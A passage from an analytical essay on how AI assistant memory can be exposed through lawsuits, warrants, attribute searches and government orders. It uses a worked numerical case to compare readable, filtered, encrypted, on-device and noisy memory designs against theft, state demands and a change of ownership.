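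Lawsuits brought by other people can also make a user's chats public. In December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations by the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who had killed eight people, six of them children. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep the logs secret in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to remove most of the redactions.

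As of the end of 2026, American police generally need a warrant to get chats from an operator, but a user can't count on keeping those chats out of court.

### One person or everyone who fits

In an attribute search, investigators start with a fact and look for everyone who matches it, including many people nobody suspects of anything, whereas a warrant for one person's account starts with a reason to suspect that person. American police already run attribute searches using geofence warrants, which cover everyone whose phone was near a place at a certain time, and keyword warrants, which cover everyone who searched for a phrase.

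The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's Location History, a record of users' positions about every two minutes. They used it in three steps:

1. Google supplied unnamed data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
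2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, including outside the circle. The data showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.
3. Police chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

On 29 June 2026 the Court held that police had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan compared location records to the emails, documents and calendars that people keep on Google's servers but reasonably regard as their own. She rejected the government's argument that users had given up their privacy by sharing the data with Google. The Court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, and left the appeals court to judge whether police had enough grounds at each step.

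Kagan's reasoning applies well to assistant memory, because a profile is at least as revealing as a map of someone's movements and users treat the profile as their own. But the ruling covers only location data. Pfefferkorn predicted before the decision that it wouldn't settle the law for AI, because many lower courts had read the Court's previous ruling on digital searches narrowly.

In December 2025, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court sided with the police in a case about keyword searches. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) reports that police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. John Kurtz had looked up the address twice, a few hours before the attack. DNA from a cigarette he threw away matched, and he confessed to this assault and four others, TechSpot reports.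 The lead opinion held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary internet searches because they use the internet voluntarily (Kim, in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*). That argument looks weaker now that the US Supreme Court has rejected a similar one about location data.

Courts may also rule too late to help. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A Colorado court did much the same with a keyword warrant in 2023.

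The *Hoehner* warrant also involved a search across users, though a very narrow one, because only one account was likely to contain that exact text. Pfefferkorn infers that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that entered a particular prompt. A search by attribute would return far more people. If 2% of an assistant's 500,000 users in a city seem to fast during Ramadan, a search for them would return 10,000 names, and being on that list would not be evidence of a crime.

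An agency looking for immigrants, unlike police looking for one robber, might want a list of every user who matches its search. A criminal warrant is poorly suited to this, because overstaying a visa is a civil matter. The greater danger is a new law or a loose interpretation of an existing one, like the interpretation that let the IRS send ICE tens of thousands of addresses.

### Preparations before a demand arrives

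Storing less data reduces what an operator can be made to hand over under any kind of demand. With a 90-day limit, an operator might have only about 75 entries to hand over for a long-term user, instead of the 1,500 it might otherwise hold after five years. The limit has to be in place before a demand arrives, because deleting data afterward may be a crime and a court can suspend deletion, as one did in the copyright case against OpenAI.

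Next, the operator should not index users by sensitive attributes. If its software has already labelled users by religion, an agency can ask for the list, whereas an operator without labels can truthfully say that none exists. This protection is weak if the profiles are readable, because a model could read them and produce the list. A profile of 1,500 entries has about 150,000 characters, or roughly 37,500 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read a million such profiles for about $3,750.

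Users have much stronger protection if the provider holds no readable copy of their data. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Encrypting assistant memory with keys held only on users' devices would do the same. Police could still seize Mira's phone, but she would probably know, and they would have to seize phones one person at a time.

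An operator that must keep a server-side key can split control between countries. Storing the data abroad isn't enough, because a US law of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company keeps it. A subsidiary such as OpenAI's Irish company adds a legal hurdle, but the parent may still be able to get at the data. A better arrangement uses an independent organisation:

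1. The operator creates a random number as long as the key and combines the two mathematically.
2. It keeps the result and gives the random number to the foreign organisation, then destroys the original key. Neither part reveals anything alone.
3. When Mira needs her memory, both parts go to a secure enclave, which rebuilds the key, uses it and erases it.

The foreign organisation can then refuse to help with a mass search. But if its servers go down, Mira's memory stops working too.

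The operator should also insist on narrow demands. OpenAI requires agencies to identify the account unambiguously and state the period they want. Limiting disclosure to that period is hard with memory, because a summary written in March 2026 may contain facts from 2023. If a warrant covers only March 2026, the operator should produce the entries dated that month and withhold the summary unless the warrant clearly includes it. The operator can do this only if each entry keeps the date of the conversation it came from.

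Telling users about a demand gives them a chance to challenge it. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to notify users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids notice or there is an emergency. Courts often forbid notice with secrecy orders. OpenAI says it notifies users once such an order has expired.

The operator should publish how many demands it receives and how many accounts they cover. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* has separate headings for criminal and administrative subpoenas, wiretaps, national security orders and foreign requests, so readers can notice a new kind of demand more easily than they could from OpenAI's three totals. AI companies should also count demands for attribute searches separately, including those they refuse.

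Some of these preparations rest on policies or legal rights that a legislature can remove, as Congress did with census secrecy in March 1942.

| Preparation | After a hostile change in the law |
|---|---|
| Hold less | Deleted data stays out of reach, but a law could require longer retention in future |
| No index by sensitive attribute | Fails if the law makes the operator build one |
| No readable copy | Holds until the operator has to change its software |
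| Control split between countries | Holds if only one country changes its law and the foreign organisation is independent |
| Narrow demands | Fails, except where courts still enforce constitutional limits |
| Notice to users | Fails if the law requires secrecy |
| Published counts | Fails if the law requires secrecy, though earlier reports remain public |

### Orders to alter software

Encryption protects data from a demand to disclose it, so governments have also tried to change the encryption. In 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the case after finding another way to unlock it, so the courts never settled whether they could force a company to write such software.

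British law is more explicit. The Home Office can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that makes a company change its services so the authorities can use their surveillance powers, as Liberty (2026) explains. Apple received one aimed at Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud data, including backups, with keys held only on users' devices. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. It remained available everywhere else, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

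Apple's first legal challenge ended without a ruling on whether such an order was lawful. The government then narrowed its demand to British users, and Apple went back to court (Constantin, 2026, in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that one did (Martin, 2026, in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). In the first half of 2027, the tribunal will consider whether the notice is lawful.

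An operator that encrypted memory with client-held keys could receive a similar notice. It might respond as Apple did, by removing the encryption in one country, but that would leave new entries readable. Turning off persistent memory there would protect users better, and it would disrupt them less than losing their backups would, because the assistant would still work. The operator should build in advance an easy way to disable memory for a whole country without first uploading readable profiles.

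Secretly changing the app would be worse than openly withdrawing it, because users would keep trusting it. Published code and version logs can expose such a change, but they don't give the operator the right to refuse a demand to make it.

### The case for lawful access

The British government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that "the online world is no different." It says elected governments and independent judges should decide how to balance privacy and safety, rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies". This argument is serious because a company that puts data beyond the reach of any warrant makes a decision for the whole public, including future victims of crime who never agreed to it.

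Some crimes would also go unsolved. Kurtz had attacked five people, and police found him through a keyword search that started without a suspect. In the *Hoehner* case, investigators trying to identify the administrator of several abuse sites had prompts to search for but no name, though they may have identified him by means other than OpenAI's data. Requiring investigators to name a person first would have ruled out both searches.

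Companies also discover crimes that no investigator has asked about. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation and received 794 requests from governments. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports. An operator that can't read uploads would find far less of this material, unless software inside the protected system detected and reported it. In an emergency, such as when someone has told an assistant where they are holding a hostage, police may also have no time to find and unlock that person's phone.

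Defenders of encryption often argue that government access would drive criminals to another service. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, disputed this in 2018 because they thought many criminals would stay even if they knew access was possible. Many people also tell ChatGPT incriminating things, even though OpenAI says publicly that it answers warrants.

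Searching stored profiles differs from searching homes in scale. Officers can search only so many homes in a day, and the neighbours notice. Once an operator can read every profile, searching a million takes little more effort than searching one, and a later government inherits that ability. The same agency can also use it for very different purposes. Pfefferkorn notes that Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that obtained the *Hoehner* warrant, has used WhatsApp data in an immigration investigation.

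These arguments justify access to a suspect's recent conversations better than they justify keeping everyone's profile readable. If an operator encrypted memory with client-held keys but kept requests readable for seven days to detect abuse, police who learned of a threat could have the operator immediately preserve the suspect's chats from the past week, then return with a warrant. For older entries, they would need the suspect's phone. Police would lose some cases, particularly old ones and those in which they can't find or unlock the phone. A legislature could reasonably decide that this loss is too great, but that decision would also keep every user's profile readable to whoever runs the operator or the government next.

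## Comparing whole memory designs on a worked case

Filters, encryption, noise and deletion each stop some kinds of misuse, but an operator has to choose a complete design. Suppose an assistant has run for five years and has 10 million users. Of these, 1%, or 100,000 people, share an attribute that has become dangerous to have, as Mira's religion might after a change of government. Someone now wants a list of these people.

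Governments do ask for such lists. In 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, subpoenaed the names and contact details of Jewish faculty and students at the University of Pennsylvania. A judge ordered the university to comply, but the agency dropped the subpoena in July 2026 (Wiessner, 2026, *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names*). A faculty group later won an appeal that cancelled the judge's order (Unglesbee, 2026, *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn ‘off the books’*). The agency was investigating antisemitism, so its stated purpose was to protect the people on the list, but the list would have been just as useful to someone who wanted to harm them.

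### The assumptions

All the numbers in the case are assumptions, chosen so that a reader can check the arithmetic and replace any of them:

- Over five years, every holder's conversations reveal the attribute at least once.
- A model that searches readable profiles finds every holder whose stored entries reveal the attribute. It also wrongly names one in 1,000 of the other 9.9 million users, or 9,900 people, and makes the same mistakes each time.
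- In the design with a category filter and 90-day expiry, the filter has missed a revealing entry for 10% of holders within the past 90 days.
- After a new owner takes over, 70% of users keep using the assistant for another year, install its updates and reveal the attribute again if they have it.
- In the design with noisy attributes, each user's phone works out the right yes-or-no answer, then sends a single answer that is true 75% of the time.

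The comparison also needs a measure of usefulness: out of 100 requests that a complete memory would improve, how many lose that improvement. These figures are rougher than the others. Some evidence supports the estimate of 15 for the filter and expiry. When Chen and colleagues replaced private details with asterisks, three memory systems lost 8 to 13 percentage points of accuracy on the test that more closely resembled ordinary chats. Expiry would reduce usefulness a little further. The other two estimates are guesses: 5 for client-held keys, mainly because of lost keys and missing background processing, and 25 for a smaller model on the device.

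### Five designs and three events

Each cell gives the number of people correctly named, then the number wrongly named.

| Design | A thief copies the database once | A government demands the names | A new owner changes the terms, after a year | Requests that lose memory's help, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent readable profile | 100,000; 9,900 | 100,000; 9,900 | 100,000; 9,900 | 0 |
| Readable, with filter and 90-day expiry | 10,000; 9,900 | 10,000; 9,900 | 73,000; 9,900 | 15 |
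| Client-held keys and an enclave | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 70,000; 6,900 | 5 |
| On the device | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 70,000; 6,900 | 25 |
| Central store of noisy attributes | 75,000; 2,475,000 | 75,000; 2,475,000 | 70,000; 0 | 100 |

If profiles are permanent and readable, all three misusers get the same list. At the token price assumed earlier, a model could read all 10 million profiles for about $37,500, which even a thief could afford. The thieves who sorted 23andMe's customers by ancestry had a million lines of data on Ashkenazi people and data on more than 300,000 users of Chinese descent, according to TechRadar's *UK and Canada governments launch full investigation into 23andMe mega breach*.

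The filter and expiry protect 90,000 holders from a single theft or demand. They protect far fewer from a new owner, who can switch both off. The owner starts with the 10,000 holders already exposed and gains 70% of the other 90,000 over the year, for a total of 73,000.

With client-held keys or on-device memory, the thief and the government find nothing readable on the servers. A new owner has to change the app so that it sends back the profile of each user who opens it. That change exposes 70,000 holders and everything their devices have stored over five years. The filter design exposes slightly more people after a year, but mostly through what they have said since the sale.

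The table assumes that the government can demand only data that already exists. If it can also order the operator to change its software, as British law allows, the government's results after a year are the same as the new owner's. The 30,000 holders who stop using the assistant stay protected under both encrypted designs, provided no copies of their keys exist elsewhere.

The noisy store gives a very inaccurate list until someone changes the app. The phone needs the true answer before it can add noise, so a changed app can send the true answer instead. A new owner would also inherit the old noisy answers of people who had left. Of those 3 million people, 765,000 would have answered "yes", 22,500 of them correctly.

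The noisy store is also useless as a personal memory. A stored "yes" raises the chance that a user has the attribute from 1% to only 2.9%, so the assistant's best guess for every user is still "no", and it can't safely adapt its answers to anyone. The store works well for the operator's statistics, because it estimates the number of users who have the attribute to within about 2,700.

### When a list that is 97% wrong protects people

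The noisy list contains 2.55 million names, and 97% of them are wrong. Whether that protects anyone depends mostly on how much acting on a wrong name harms the misuser.

Suppose a police force wants to visit everyone on a list, and each visit takes one officer an hour. The noisy list would take 2.55 million hours, or about 1,275 officers working full-time for a year, which is 34 hours for each holder found. The list from readable profiles would take about 55 officers for a year, at little more than an hour per holder. A force with 100 officers to spare could therefore finish only the second list within a year.

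Now suppose that the government wants to cancel people's benefits or refuse them travel documents. A computer can do that to 2.55 million people as easily as to 100,000. Compared with a search of readable profiles, the noise would protect the 25,000 holders whose phones happened to answer "no", but the government would also penalize 2,475,000 people without the attribute, which is 99 for each holder protected.

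Governments have acted on lists this poor. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and the state took away their benefits, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The system flagged 53,633 cases. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports, though the share may have been different among the cases it didn't review. Even victims who could prove the mistake waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

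*One Person, One Vote* (2020) examined a proposal to clean voter rolls by matching names and birth dates to find people registered in two places, then removing the older registration. In the states with the best data, the proposal could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. By comparison, the noisy list wrongly names only 33 people for each person it names correctly. Known errors don't always stop a government from using a system. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that in September the US Supreme Court let the government resume using, for the time being, a citizenship tool that had mistakenly flagged some eligible voters. The tool had processed tens of millions of voter records before a judge blocked it in June.

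The noisy list is also worth stealing for a misuser who wants to avoid errors, because it can be combined with another source to produce a more accurate list. Suppose a marketing database flags 80% of holders and 1% of everyone else. It then flags 80,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so 45% of its names are right. If the misuser keeps only the people who also appear on the noisy list, 60,000 correct names and 24,750 wrong ones remain, and 71% are right. This calculation assumes that the phone's coin tosses are independent of the database's mistakes, which is true of any fair coin.

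The list is so inaccurate only because the attribute is rare and each phone answers once. If 30% of users had the attribute, 56% of the "yes" answers would be correct. If phones added fresh noise every month, someone misusing the data could combine a year of answers into a list almost as accurate as one made from readable profiles.

The counts leave out one benefit of wrong names. Everyone on the noisy list can truthfully say it is probably wrong about them, and that should matter a lot in a fair hearing. Someone named from a readable profile would instead have to explain away their own words.

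### Changing the assumptions

The filter's 10% miss rate is the easiest assumption to compare with evidence. The best filter that Chen and colleagues trained scored 87% for finding private details on their harder test and 95% on the easier one. OpenAI's publicly available filter scored 34% and 86%, but it covers only eight categories and seemed to perform poorly on Chinese text, which made up half the harder test. These scores are only a rough guide to detection rates. A 10% miss rate is plausible for a filter built for the job and optimistic for a ready-made one.

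Those scores count details, though, and a person may reveal the same attribute many times. Suppose each holder mentions it once a month and the filter misses 10% of mentions, independently of one another. With a 90-day limit, three mentions are at risk at any time, and the chance that at least one got through is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

That would expose 27,000 holders to a single theft instead of 10,000. If the filter missed two-thirds of mentions, it would expose about 96,000, and the design would offer almost no protection. In practice misses are correlated, because a filter that doesn't recognise someone's phrasing will probably miss it every time. The misses then fall on the same people, so fewer holders are exposed in total.

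None of this changes how the readable and encrypted designs rank against each other. A theft exposes the most holders under the permanent-profile design, fewer under the design with a filter and expiry, and none with client-held keys or on-device memory. Only the noisy store's rank changes. It exposes 75,000 holders, which is fewer than the filter design exposes once the filter misses more than 37% of monthly mentions.

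The other uncertain assumption is that 70% of users stay. If researchers quickly publicized the change to the app and only 20% of users stayed, client-held keys would leave 20,000 holders exposed and the filter design 28,000. If 95% stayed, the figures would be 95,000 and 95,500. Client-held keys never do worse than the filter, but their advantage nearly disappears when almost nobody leaves. If the change becomes public, holders may leave sooner than other users because they have more to fear.

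Client-held keys therefore do at least as well as the filter and expiry in every event, and under these assumptions they reduce usefulness less. The filter design would be more useful only if client-held keys spoiled more than 15 requests in 100. An operator might still choose the filter because it is easier to build, or because it lets staff read conversations to detect abuse.

On-device memory ties with client-held keys on exposure when only stored memory is counted, but it loses five times as many requests. An enclave's operator still records when people use it, and if access times before dawn revealed a tenth of holders, a thief could name 10,000 of them without decrypting anything. On-device memory avoids this when the model also runs on the phone. Its users can also refuse an update and keep the old version, whereas an enclave's operator can stop serving anyone who refuses. These advantages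 may justify the weaker model for someone in real danger, and better phones could run stronger ones.

### Applying the questions from population registers

The six questions drawn from the history of registers reveal differences that a count of names can't. With either readable design, the operator can search profiles by attribute on any day, for less than half a cent per profile and with no sign that users could notice. With client-held keys or on-device memory, the operator must first change the app, which published code can reveal, and then gets each additional name only when another person opens the app.

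Expiry does most to limit what someone can infer by combining entries, because a store that deletes entries after 90 days never holds Mira's breakfasts from both Februaries at once. Client-held keys prevent the operator from reading the two entries, but both stay on her phone, where a modified app or a relative who knows her passcode could find them.

If the operator changes its mind about protecting privacy, it still can't recover entries it has already deleted everywhere or data it never received, and it can't remove the noise from answers that phones have already sent. Every other protection in these designs depends on software that someone can rewrite.

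Totals for small areas can also help someone find a holder's home. With readable profiles, the operator can count the holders on each street almost exactly. With the noisy store, a street with 40 users and no holders would produce 10 "yes" answers on average, and the same street with one holder would produce 10.5, so the count reveals almost nothing about whether a holder lives there. The encrypted designs produce no such totals unless the operator builds a way to report them.

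An operator with permanent readable profiles has to find every copy, including backups, summaries and exports, before anyone else does. With client-held keys, Mira can make all the operator's copies unreadable by destroying her keys. Seltzer and Anderson noted in 2001 that the Netherlands deliberately kept its modern population register decentralised. On-device memory decentralises storage much further, with one store per person, though phone backups may gather the stores together again in a provider's cloud without users noticing.

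### Protections that combine and protections that overlap

Two protections combine well when different events defeat them. If a single decision can remove both, the second adds little.

Filters and expiry work well together because expiry limits how many chances the filter has to fail. In the example with one mention a month, a filter that misses 10% of mentions exposes 27% of holders if the operator deletes entries after 90 days. Without expiry, the filter would have to catch all 60 mentions over five years, and it would miss at least one for 99.8% of holders, so nearly as many would be exposed as with no filter.

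This works only if deletion works. When Jarin and colleagues deleted everything from accounts trained on ordinary chats, the assistants still revealed facts about sensitive events in 17.5% of tests on average, and life events in 20%. If 17.5% of expired entries likewise stayed readable, the older mentions would put another group at risk, and the share of holders exposed would rise from 27% to about 73%. An operator with a mediocre filter may gain more by fixing deletion than by improving the filter.

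Client-held keys combine well with filtering and expiry. Suppose Mira's phone filters entries before storing them and deletes them after 90 days. A thief who copies the server still gets nothing. If a new owner changes the app, the 70,000 holders who open it no longer hand over five years of history. At the original 10% miss rate, the app finds the attribute in only 7,000 of their profiles at first and has to wait for the other 63,000 holders to mention it again. That gives researchers time to notice the change and users time to leave. However, the filter and expiry also make the assistant somewhat less helpful.

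Replacing private details with labels works best when the device keeps the originals and restores them, as in MemPrivacy, but a poor filter for finding those details can reduce usefulness as well as privacy. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 instead of their own model as the filter, accuracy on one memory system fell from 67.9% to 32.2%.

Such labels partly duplicate the protection of client-held keys. Both keep readable private details off the operator's servers, and a changed app defeats both, because the phone holds the key and the table of original details. Adding the labels still helps if someone breaks into the enclave, since the intruder would see "medical condition 1" instead of the diagnosis.

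Other pairs of protections overlap almost completely. Disk encryption with the operator's own keys and a rule that two employees must approve access both help against a thief or a curious employee. But a new owner would control both, so they count as one protection against that owner. Adding a privacy policy creates a legal claim but doesn't make access any harder.

How much a second filter helps depends on whether it misses the same people as the first. If two filters each miss 10% of the 100,000 holders for unrelated reasons, together they miss 1%, or 1,000 people, but if developers trained both on the same examples, they could miss the same 10,000. The operator can measure this by running both filters on test conversations and counting the details that neither catches, rather than multiplying their error rates.

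Some combinations increase exposure. An operator with client-held keys might collect one noisy answer from each phone to estimate how many users have an attribute, such as a particular religion. Before the collection, a thief would find no readable names, but afterwards the thief would get 2.55 million names, of which 75,000 would be correct. The noise makes collection safer, but not as safe as not asking the question. An operator can usually ask about something harmless instead, such as whether recipe suggestions were useful, and avoid creating a list of people by religion.
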